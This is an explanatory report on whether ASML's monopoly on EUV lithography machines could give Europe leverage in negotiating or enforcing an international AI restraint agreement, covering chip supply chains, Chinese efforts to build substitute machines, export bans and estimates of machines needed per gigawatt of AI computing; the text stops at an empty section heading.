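# ASML's lithography monopoly as European leverage in negotiations over AI restraint

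## What is an AI restraint agreement, and where does lithography come in?

An AI restraint agreement is a proposed international agreement that would limit who may develop frontier AI, or how far and how fast. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Governments that signed such an agreement would need a way to hold each other to it, and one candidate is control over the supply of the advanced chips that train and run frontier AI. ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on those chips.

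### What the agreement would limit

A limit on AI needs something that inspectors can count. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to count. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power suits the purpose better. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can withhold them. Regulators can measure computing power and verify the measurement, and the chip supply depends on very few firms.

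An agreement could therefore cap the computing power used to train any one model. The United States set a related threshold in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the government before very large training runs; President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Signatories could also keep an international register of AI chips, or require several parties to consent before a large training run starts. Sastry and colleagues discuss both as illustrations, and say they disagree among themselves about which of their ideas would be desirable. They also concede that computing power is a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and some narrow systems with dangerous abilities need few chips, so a limit on computing power would restrain frontier models but miss a good deal of the danger from smaller systems.

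Suppose that the United States and China agree to keep their frontier programmes under a common ceiling, and that every other signatory gives up building frontier AI. The United States and China are then *holders*, states that the agreement allows to keep or develop frontier AI. Brazil, which promises not to build it, is a *restrained state*. Japan makes the same promise as Brazil but gets a vote on any change to the ceiling. Japan then has *holder-like status*, which means that it has rights usually reserved for holders even though it does not build frontier AI. Assured access to the holders' best models would be another such right. South Korea, whose firms make much of the specialised memory in AI chips, agrees to refuse that memory to anyone who breaks the rules. It is a *supply-side enforcer*, a state that upholds an agreement by granting or refusing an input that others need.

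In this example, South Korea has also given up frontier AI, so it is both a restrained state and an enforcer, which the definitions allow.

### From the machine to the model

The chain starts when ASML ships a lithography machine to a fab, a factory that makes chips. The main fab operator is TSMC of Taiwan, which manufactures chips that other companies design. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from Clingendael, the Dutch institute for international relations, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips above 90%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The main designer is Nvidia, an American company whose chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power by Stanford's count. Google and Amazon design much of the rest.

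The finished chips go into data centres. No single firm dominates this stage, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. AI developers use this computing power, which they often rent, to train their models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best known of these developers and one of five leading ones covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

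Several companies can train a frontier model and several can house the chips, but nearly all the chips come from one manufacturer, which has only one source of EUV machines. The supply is also slow to expand. Sastry and colleagues point out that EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

ASML's machine is one of several necessary inputs to AI hardware, though it is the one with the fewest sellers. Memory and chip packaging are also bottlenecks, ASML relies on specialist suppliers, and some analysts think a fab could make high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently. Clingendael therefore goes a little too far when it concludes that the pace of AI hardware innovation effectively depends on this one Dutch company.

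### What a lithography machine does

A chip begins as a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, under a coat of light-sensitive film. The lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and its optics shrink the image and project it onto the film. Chemicals then dissolve part of the film along the pattern, and other machines etch the exposed silicon or deposit material on it. The fab repeats this dozens of times, layer upon layer. How fine the pattern can be depends mostly on the light. For the narrowest line in a dense pattern, engineers use the approximation

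$$\text{line width} \approx k_1 \, \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and $k_1$ stands for everything else in the process. In a single exposure $k_1$ cannot fall below 0.25.

DUV immersion lithography, the older method, uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises $NA$ to 1.35. With $k_1$ at 0.3, the formula gives lines of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the same $k_1$ gives lines of about 12 nanometres, even though the standard machine's $NA$ is only 0.33. EUV machines are far harder to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors instead of passing through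 lenses. To produce the light, a laser turns droplets of molten tin into plasma tens of thousands of times a second. A fab can get below 43 nanometres with DUV by exposing the same layer several times through different masks, but every extra pass takes time and adds chances for misalignment. Canon and Nikon of Japan compete with ASML in DUV machines, but only ASML makes EUV machines.

### Europe's share of AI computing capacity

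Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, meaning the chips available to train and run AI systems. This figure is an assumption in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. The forecast is the quantitative part of a scenario project that calls for Europe to build much more capacity.

The 5% figure is reasonably consistent with the project's other numbers. The project's list of European AI data centres, which includes Norway and the United Kingdom as well as the EU, adds up to about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That is just under 7% of the roughly 30 gigawatts the world had at the start of the year. The same forecast has the world total growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would make Europe's share nearer 3% of the year-end total, so 5% falls between the two.

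Other counts measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up the performance of known machines in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, but its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total. The Austrian chamber of commerce (WKO)'s *Brussels Economic Monitor* (2026) gives the capacity of all data centres, including those that do no AI work. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* cites an Oxford University count of AI computing hubs by the operating company's nationality. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* derives national shares from customs records and domestic production.

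| Source and date | What it counts | Europe | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, March 2025 | H100-equivalents in the dataset | 50,000 (EU) | 850,000 | 110,000 |
| WKO, 2025 | Gigawatts, all data centres | 11.9 (EU) | 53.7 | 31.9 |
| GZERO Media | AI hubs by operator | 6 | 87 | 39 |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | Share of AI computing power | no separate figure | 72% | about 10% |

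The EU has about 12% of the three regions' combined data centres of all kinds, but only about 5% of their AI supercomputers. Europe's data centres evidently contain comparatively few AI chips.

Ownership is a further complication, because an agreement would have to deal with both a data centre's location and its operator. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Sweden, the Swedish government can send inspectors or cut the power, but Microsoft decides what the chips train. In the Oxford count, European companies run only six hubs, while American companies run 87, about two-thirds of the world total.

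New purchases are not closing the gap. American firms bought almost four-fifths of the world's AI-grade chips in the first half of 2026, according to *Tech race*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. That June, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called Europe "quite behind" in AI (Zafar 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*). In the default scenario of Europe 2031, Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028, then falls back to slightly above 5% by 2031.

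A state with few chips is not necessarily a restrained one. Europe 2031 puts China's share at only about 5% in H100-equivalents, and it is about 11% in gigawatts because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. The true figure may be higher, since staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound. Yet Chinese models trail the American frontier only slightly, and hardly anyone would draft an agreement that left China out of the holders. Europe lacks the models as well as the chips. ECFR finds one European system among the world's 64 best language models, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and puts it about a year behind its American competitors. As things stand, Europe would enter a negotiation as one of the parties that others ask to hold back, with little frontier AI to give up in exchange.

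Europe would also enter negotiations as the home of ASML. In the main scenario of Europe 2031, ASML is the only leverage the continent has left by 2031, and Washington then moves to take control of the company. The scenario was written to alarm readers and is not evidence of what Washington would do. But Europe does have only a twentieth of the world's AI computing capacity, yet it is home to the sole supplier of a machine that nearly all the rest depends on.

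### A chokepoint is not yet leverage

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that buyers cannot avoid or soon replace. Counting suppliers can establish that one exists. Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision with a threat or offer. It depends on what that party wants, how it could respond, and whether it believes the threat or offer.

Writers on the subject often infer political leverage from control over supply. ECFR, for instance, argues that the West has leverage because the G7 and EU economies, South Korea and Taiwan supplied 81% of China's imports of chipmaking equipment in 2024, with 21% coming from the Netherlands alone. These figures don't show whether Beijing would change any policy to keep the machines coming, and ECFR itself observes that restrictions drive China towards making its own. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental,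 Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, is more careful, writing that control over such bottlenecks "may" give states and corporations structural power.

ASML's history shows that a country can have a chokepoint without having the leverage. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recounts how Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop exports of high-end lithography machines to China, over ASML's opposition. The Netherlands introduced its own export controls in 2023. The chokepoint was Dutch, but the Netherlands changed its policy under American pressure, so whatever leverage there was in that episode belonged to the United States.

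### Forcing an agreement and enforcing one

Europe might use ASML to bring about an AI restraint agreement or to uphold one that others had already made. It might be able to do one but not the other.

To force an agreement, European governments would have to threaten states that do not want one. For example, the Dutch government might announce that no more EUV machines will leave Veldhoven until the United States and China sign. China already does without ASML's best machines, so a halt would first hurt TSMC and other fabs outside China, and then the American companies that buy most of their chips. Europe would be threatening its main ally and ASML's best customers without a treaty to justify it, and would have to convince them that it would accept the losses and retaliation. It would also need the legal power to stop the shipments, which it may not hold alone.

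Withholding lithography machines could help enforce an agreement that states have already signed. Suppose that the United States, China and other countries have signed, and inspectors then find one of them training a model above the agreed ceiling. The Dutch government withholds new machines from that country's fabs, as the agreement requires. The refusal has the other signatories' support and targets a single violator, who knew the penalty before breaking the rule. Europe would be doing what the signatories had asked, so it would not need to outbargain them. However, the violator could keep using the lithography machines and AI chips it already had, so a refusal to ship new equipment could take effect too late to stop the violation that prompted it.

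## Can advanced AI chips be made without ASML?

Withholding lithography machines only hurts a country that has no other way to print chips. Chinese fabs can make fairly advanced AI chips without EUV by using the older DUV immersion method, but this is costly, and nearly all their immersion machines also come from ASML. No fab has yet made chips of this class without ASML's machines.

### Inside an EUV machine

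Every second, a nozzle shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin, each thinner than a human hair, across a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, which emits EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the rest of the machine.

Every mirror on the way carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even so, a mirror reflects only about 70% of the EUV light that hits it, and the losses multiply. After ten reflections the remaining share is

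$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. The source therefore has to be very bright, which is why anyone trying to build a rival machine quotes the power of the source in watts.

The mask is also a mirror, patterned with a material that absorbs the light. A last set of mirrors shrinks the reflected pattern fourfold and projects it onto the wafer. During exposure, the mask and wafer move in opposite directions so a narrow strip of light sweeps across the whole pattern. Each new layer must align with the layer below to within a few nanometres. Engineers call this accuracy *overlay*, and a machine with poor overlay is of little use to a fab even if it prints fine lines.

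### Why nobody has copied it

ASML designs and assembles the machine, but other firms make the parts that are hardest to copy. In Germany, Trumpf makes the laser and Zeiss makes the mirrors. The light source comes from ASML's San Diego division, which was the independent company Cymer until ASML bought it in 2013. This American content gives the US government some legal control over the machines. Each machine contains over 100,000 parts from 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. It costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, according to ASML figures reported in TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

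A rival cannot order the same parts from ASML's core suppliers. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the EUV optics works only for ASML, which owns 24.9% of it, and ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else. A newcomer would need other suppliers as capable as Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, both of which led their fields before EUV work began.

A rival would also need time in working fabs. An American industry consortium started commercial development of EUV in 1997, and ASML joined two years later. ASML tried liquid xenon as the source of the plasma before settling on tin. It shipped demonstration machines from 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going, and engineers from ASML and TSMC tuned the machines together on real wafers. Canon and Nikon had the optical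 expertise but failed to turn EUV into a product. Someone who stole all of ASML's drawings could avoid ASML's failed approaches, but would still have to do most of this tuning.

### Printing one layer in several passes

A single DUV immersion exposure prints 43-nanometre lines with 43-nanometre gaps, so the pattern repeats every 86 nanometres. To pack the lines more tightly, a fab divides the pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, and prints and etches the remaining lines in the gaps. The fab must also thin each line, which it can do by adjusting the exposure and the etching. Two passes reduce the repeat distance to 43 nanometres, and four reduce it to about 21. If one pass is misaligned by a few nanometres, the lines are too close together on one side and the chip may fail.

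TSMC made its first "7-nanometre" chips this way in 2018 (the number names a generation and does not measure any part of the chip). SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022.

*The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the most detailed estimate of the penalty. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen critical layers need two to four DUV exposures each where EUV would need one. The report estimates that a Chinese fab uses 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. That may be high. If 68 steps take one pass and 12 take two to four, the total is 92 to 116 passes instead of 80, an increase of 15–45%. The report's higher estimate makes sense if it leaves out the easier layers, which can run on cheaper machines.

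Failed chips are the larger cost. The same report puts SMIC's 5-nanometre process at 40–50% more expensive than TSMC's, with a yield (the share of chips that work) as low as 20%. Both numbers are rough, because they come from a March 2025 trade-press item that projected the cost of a process SMIC had not yet finished. If the extra cost is 45% per wafer, and yields are 20% at SMIC and 80% at TSMC, each working SMIC chip costs 5.8 times as much as TSMC's (1.45 × 80/20).

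Large chips suffer most. If defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre, then a chip of area $A$ escapes them all with a probability of roughly

$$Y \approx e^{-AD}$$

When $D$ is 0.2, a phone processor of one square centimetre has a yield of 82%, while a data-centre AI chip of eight square centimetres made on the same production line has a yield of 20%. Designers can save some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but the difference in yield remains large.

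This explains why TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged that yields on SMIC's newest process, N+3, would be too low for data-centre AI chips. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were built, did find that SMIC had used DUV to make a production-quality phone processor on N+3.

The American Enterprise Institute expects China to meet Huawei's target of 1.6 million AI processor dies (the bare chips, before packaging) in 2026. This forecast is compatible with TechInsights' judgement because Huawei can rely on SMIC's older and better-tested 7-nanometre process. TechInsights also judges whether a process is good enough for the market, a standard that matters less to Huawei, which cannot buy from TSMC and has the Chinese state behind it. A government determined to build frontier AI in breach of a treaty might accept costs that would ruin an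 ordinary chipmaker.

Volume is a harder limit than price. The American Enterprise Institute estimates Chinese output at only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry, even though it wants tighter controls and so has reason to stress what China can do.

This output still depends on ASML. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML and stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. The AI Futures Project uses a figure of 98.7% for ASML's share of the immersion lithography market in 2024, while the American Enterprise Institute puts its share at 90%. Nikon supplies almost all of the rest. Multiple exposure therefore weakens a ban on EUV machines, but a country that relies on the technique still needs DUV machines from ASML or a maker of its own.

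### The Chinese-made DUV machines of July 2026

China may now have its own maker of immersion DUV machines. On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun to produce them and planned to make about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell by more than 8% on the day of the report. Reuters then named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one unnamed source.

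Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026) names a different maker, Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. The accounts probably describe the same effort. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, according to the Reuters story published in The Standard as *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). Aishengna has also taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's oldest lithography firm.

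Reuters called this mass production, which is an overstatement for five machines. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, so the Chinese plan for 2027 is about 15% of that number. Some key parts still come from Japan, and Hartware points out that nobody outside the project knows the machine's overlay, output or reliability. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's models.

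It is also unlikely to be suited to making advanced chips yet. The AI Futures Project compares the model Yuliangsheng had planned for 2027 with one ASML first shipped in 2009, which was suited to 28-nanometre chips. ASML took another six years to release the immersion machine that China later bought in large numbers to make 7-nanometre chips.

The announcement is less significant than the reported customers for the first machines: SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and Hua Hong, another large chipmaker. Chinese fabs have usually avoided domestic lithography machines. SMEE had a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but never sold it commercially. A toolmaker improves its machine by seeing what goes wrong on thousands of real wafers, and until now Chinese toolmakers have had little chance to do so. If SMIC uses the new machines in production, they will probably improve much faster than SMEE's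 did.

### China's EUV prototype

The EUV programme is separate and much less mature. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-run laboratory in Shenzhen, with heavy involvement from Huawei, had built a prototype EUV machine. The team included former ASML engineers working under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart to learn how to copy them. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip as of September 2026 (TrendForce, 2026).

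The optics are particularly difficult. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* describes China's struggle to match the precision of Western suppliers. Mirrors that are slightly too rough scatter light and blur the pattern, which a better laser cannot correct.

The light source is weak as well. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt source and said that 90% of it was Chinese-made. ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of about 250 watts. At a sixteenth of the power, each exposure takes roughly 16 times as long, so a fab would need many more machines for the same output. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away, an estimate that covers only the source and not the rest of the machine.

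Some reports about Chinese EUV machines have been wrong. In March 2025, Chinese media claimed that Huawei would start trial production with its own EUV machines that year and mass production in 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source confirmed this. There is better evidence for the Shenzhen prototype, because Reuters had several sources close to the project, but no outsider has published an inspection of the machine.

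### How far behind is China?

Published estimates for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to 2044. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that Beijing officially aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but that people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project expects large-scale use in the late 2030s or later.

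| Whose estimate | What China would have achieved | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official target, in TechSpot | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in TechSpot | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Patel, in AI Futures Project | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7-nanometre production on Chinese DUV machines | 2032–2038 |
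| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 5-nanometre production on Chinese EUV machines | 2037–2044 |

Much of the disagreement disappears once printing a working chip is treated as a separate milestone from fabs relying on the machine. ASML itself had what could be called pre-commercial machines from 2006 until 2019. China could print a working chip in 2030, as the insiders expect, and still need most of another decade before its fabs relied on the machine.

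The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate in two ways when China could reach 5-nanometre production with its own EUV machines. The first starts from the 23 years between the beginning of commercial EUV development in 1997 and TSMC's first 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020. China's effort began in either 2015, when EUV became a goal of national industrial policy, or 2021, when Huawei and others stepped up the work, so the same interval gives 2038 or 2044. The second matches the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006–2008, which came 12 to 14 years before 5-nanometre production, and gives 2037–2039.

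A forecast based on one company's history is fragile, and the people who made this one say it should be adjusted for other factors. Some could help China move faster than ASML did. China already knows that tin works for generating EUV light and xenon doesn't. It has hired people who built ASML's EUV machines, its hackers have broken into ASML more than once, and the state investment fund that covers lithography aims to invest $48 billion. AI tools may also speed up the software and simulation work. Other factors could slow China down. Its suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf had. They hold less than 1% of the market even for the light-sensitive films that older DUV machines need, and have barely started on films for EUV. Export controls on other chipmaking tools also make it harder to test an EUV machine under realistic conditions.

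These considerations conflict, but the first group seems to make a stronger case for a small number of slow, expensive machines than for an industry. China could plausibly make some EUV chips in the early 2030s. To make enough of them to do without ASML before the second half of the decade, it would have to move considerably faster than ASML did at almost every stage.

### Canon's stamp and the American start-ups

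In Canon's method, nanoimprint lithography, a machine presses a patterned mask into a liquid film on the wafer, hardens the film with ultraviolet light and lifts the mask off. Because the machine does not project an image, the wavelength of light does not limit how fine the pattern can be. However, nothing shrinks the pattern, so the mask must carry every detail at its final size. The mask also touches the wafer, so a speck of dust can spoil both.

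Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine in October 2023 and shipped one to a research consortium in Texas the following year. Canon claims the machine can print lines 14 nanometres wide, which it says is fine enough for 5-nanometre chips. But an AI processor also needs dozens of well-aligned layers with very few defects over a large area. These are harder to achieve than narrow lines, and Canon's figure is little evidence of either. Memory chips suit the machine better because they contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones. If Canon did succeed with processors, Japan would share the chokepoint with the Netherlands, and both governments would have to enforce an agreement on AI restraint.

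Two American start-ups use particle accelerators to produce the light for lithography. One of them, Substrate in San Francisco, is trying to build a complete X-ray lithography machine to compete with ASML's. In October 2025 it showed test patterns with features of about 12 nanometres, which is close to what a standard EUV machine prints in one exposure. The patterns came from the company's own demonstration, and they don't show how many wafers the machine can print in an hour or how well it aligns one layer with the next.

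xLight has a narrower aim. It wants to generate EUV light with a free-electron laser, in which magnets make a beam of fast electrons emit light, and pipe the light to ASML's scanners inside the fab. Success would replace the tin source from San Diego and leave the fab dependent on ASML for everything else. It might even prolong the monopoly, because ASML's customers would get more wafers out of ASML's machines.

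Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on another accelerator source. Tom's Hardware reports that it would need a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference and remains an academic project. The AI Futures Project advises heavy scepticism about such alternatives, since producing EUV light is a long way from running a commercial machine. None of these alternatives looks likely to supply fabs in quantity before the early 2030s.

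### Do export bans shorten the monopoly?

ASML will probably remain the only supplier of EUV machines for large-scale chipmaking until at least the early 2030s, and more likely until the second half of that decade. Its dominance in DUV immersion will weaken sooner, starting in China. Fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States may still depend on ASML after Chinese fabs no longer do, because they would have little reason to switch to an inferior machine from a politically risky supplier.

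ASML argues that export bans bring this date closer. It objects to the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 that would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. On a call with reporters in October, the company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) relays the remark from Reuters in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in promoting it. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has given a similar warning, citing Huawei's progress.

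ASML stands to lose revenue from tighter limits on exports to China. China provided roughly 16% of its net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), and the company expects about 20% for the full year. dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft ASML auf 'Outperform'* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that a complete ban on immersion exports to China would put 16% of current revenue at risk. JPMorgan's analysts expect the MATCH Act to leave ASML's 2028 revenue about 10% below forecasts, according to Alliancy's *Champions européens* (2026). ASML would therefore oppose the bill whether or not it sped up Chinese substitution, so its warnings add little to the evidence.

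Independent evidence supports the argument, though. Chinese fabs that can buy from ASML have strong commercial reasons to do so, which leaves domestic toolmakers with few wafers to learn from. A ban removes the better option and gives fabs more reason to buy domestic tools. The AI Futures Project observes that sales by Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools jumped after controls pushed fabs towards them. Huawei began supporting Chinese equipment makers after it lost access to TSMC in September 2020, and SiCarrier was founded the following year.

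China wanted its own lithography machines long before the export bans. The state backed SMEE's work on DUV from 2002, began another lithography programme in 2008 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. The Netherlands first blocked an EUV sale to China in 2019. Continued sales would therefore not have persuaded Beijing to give up. They also help China's engineers, who can study the machines or strip them for parts. The Shenzhen prototype contains parts from ASML machines.

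Sales also add to what Chinese fabs can produce in the meantime. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a House Select Committee on the CCP investigation of toolmakers' business in China, found Chinese firms aggressively buying advanced DUV machines that the rules barred only certain named companies from buying. A ban can therefore work even if it leads China to replace ASML's machines sooner. China might have its own 7-nanometre-capable machines in 2032 instead of 2035, say, and still make fewer AI chips over the whole period because it could not buy ASML's.

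ASML's claim is most convincing for immersion DUV, where Chinese fabs can still choose their supplier and a ban would stop them. It is much weaker for EUV, because no Chinese fab has ever received an EUV machine and the incentive to develop one is already about as strong as a ban can make it.

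## How fast would a cut in supply slow AI computing?

If ASML stopped shipping EUV machines, fabs would carry on making AI chips with the machines they already own. The world's AI computing capacity would keep growing for years, but more slowly than planned. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would do more damage, because existing machines would start to fail. A remote shutdown could stop EUV printing at once, if ASML has that power.

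| Measure | What stops | First effect on chip output | Can it be reversed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing new machines | Growth in fab capacity | After about a year | Yes, but only as fast as ASML can deliver the missing machines |
| Withdrawing service and parts | Existing machines, as they break down | Probably within months | Mostly, after repairs and readjustment |
| Disabling machines remotely | All EUV printing on those machines | Probably within weeks | In principle, if the machines restart undamaged |

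### How many machines ASML makes

ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to the *Financial performance* chapter of its latest annual report. Four of the 48 were high-NA machines, a newer type with wider optics that prints finer lines. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard machines. Patel had estimated about 70 in March. Press figures for yearly output range from about 40 to 70, mostly because some are based on past sales and others on current capacity.

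ASML plans to raise output by 30% in 2027, and Jacob (2026), in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, puts the target at about 85 machines. Another 30% increase would bring output to 110 in 2028, and by October ASML was considering adding perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Patel had expected output to reach only a little over 100 by the end of the decade, because ASML's suppliers are slow to expand. Fouquet now says that suppliers, including Zeiss, are not the limit. But the first phase of ASML's new Dutch campus will not open until 2029, so until then growth has to come largely from assembling machines faster.

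At the end of 2025, ASML had unfilled orders worth €38.8 billion. EUV machines made up €25.5 billion of this backlog, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's revenue from 17 EUV machines was €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). At that price, the EUV backlog was about 105 machines, more than a year and a half of output at the 2026 rate. The number is lower if customers ordered many high-NA machines, which cost about $400 million each.

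Customers' fabs already run several times as many EUV machines as ASML makes in a year. Patel estimated this installed base at 250 to 300 machines in March 2026, and deliveries since then have probably raised it to between 300 and 350.

In October, ASML said that it would not be able to meet demand in either 2027 or 2028. If the Dutch government blocked a sale to one country during this shortage, ASML could offer the machine to the next customer in the queue. The company would lose little money, and the world would make about as many chips as before, in different places. Refusing sales to a single country can therefore punish that country, but slowing AI everywhere would take a general embargo. That would be expensive for ASML, which now demands down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. ASML would presumably have to return that money.

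The shortage may not last. TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to hold back its expansion, and some investors doubt that AI spending will continue at this pace. If spending fell, fabs would have spare machines, and an embargo would hurt them much less.

### From one machine to a gigawatt

The number of chips that one EUV machine can support in a year is

$$\text{chips per machine-year} = \frac{\text{wafer exposures per hour} \times \text{hours in use}}{\text{EUV exposures per wafer}} \times \text{good chips per wafer}$$

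where a wafer exposure is one pass of one wafer through the machine, for one layer.

Patel gives values for every term except the last. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or 7,884 hours a year, making about 591,000 exposures. A wafer for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, needs about 20 EUV exposures, so one machine can handle about 29,600 of these wafers a year.

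The number of good chips per wafer is the least certain input, because chipmakers keep their yields secret. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for roughly 65 chips of eight square centimetres. Assuming 70% of them work, each wafer produces about 45 good chips, and one machine supports about 1.3 million chips a year.

But these processors cannot work without memory, and memory makers need EUV machines too. For a gigawatt of Rubin chips, Patel estimates 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM, the type of memory that AI processors use. The 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million of Patel's total of about 2 million EUV exposures. Nearly half of the EUV work therefore goes into the other chips, mostly memory, at about five exposures per wafer. This is consistent with heise online's *Lithography systems*, which puts memory makers' share of ASML's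 backlog at 40%, though that figure covers all of ASML's products, not just EUV machines.

With memory included, one machine supports about 730,000 processors a year instead of 1.3 million. Even this is probably too high, because it implies that a gigawatt data centre holds about 2.5 million processors at 400 watts each, and large AI chips draw more than that. The discrepancy arises partly because the 3-nanometre wafers also have to supply the data centre's ordinary processors and networking chips.

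The number of machines per gigawatt does not depend on the yield assumption, because Patel's estimate is already in wafers. Dividing 2 million exposures by 591,000 per machine gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to three and a half. This confirms his arithmetic, but nobody outside the industry can easily check his inputs. The most questionable input is the machine's speed. The *Strategic report* chapter of ASML's annual report rates the current standard machine at 220 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure, and its predecessor at 160.

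| Wafers per hour | Exposures per machine-year | 3-nanometre wafers per machine-year | Machines per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 (Patel) | 591,000 | 29,600 | 3.4 |
| 160 (previous model, rated) | 1.26 million | 63,100 | 1.6 |
| 220 (current model, rated) | 1.73 million | 86,700 | 1.2 |

Patel's figure is probably closer to what fabs achieve, because a rated speed assumes a certain dose of light and a steady supply of wafers. Layers that need more light take longer, and a working fab also spends time on test wafers and adjustments. The growth in the Europe 2031 forecast is about 36 gigawatts in 2026. At 3.4 machines per gigawatt, this would occupy about 120 machines, or 40% of an installed base of 300. At the rated speed it would occupy only about 40, which is hard to believe when Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the leading maker of memory for AI chips.

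The three and a half machines needed to print a gigawatt's worth of chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion, by Patel's estimate, and a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. The machines then print another gigawatt's worth the following year. Europe would be withholding machines that cost little compared with the data centres that depend on them, so buyers would pay or concede a great deal to get them. But because the machines keep working for years, a cut in supply would do less harm to fabs that already have them.

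### Refusing new machines

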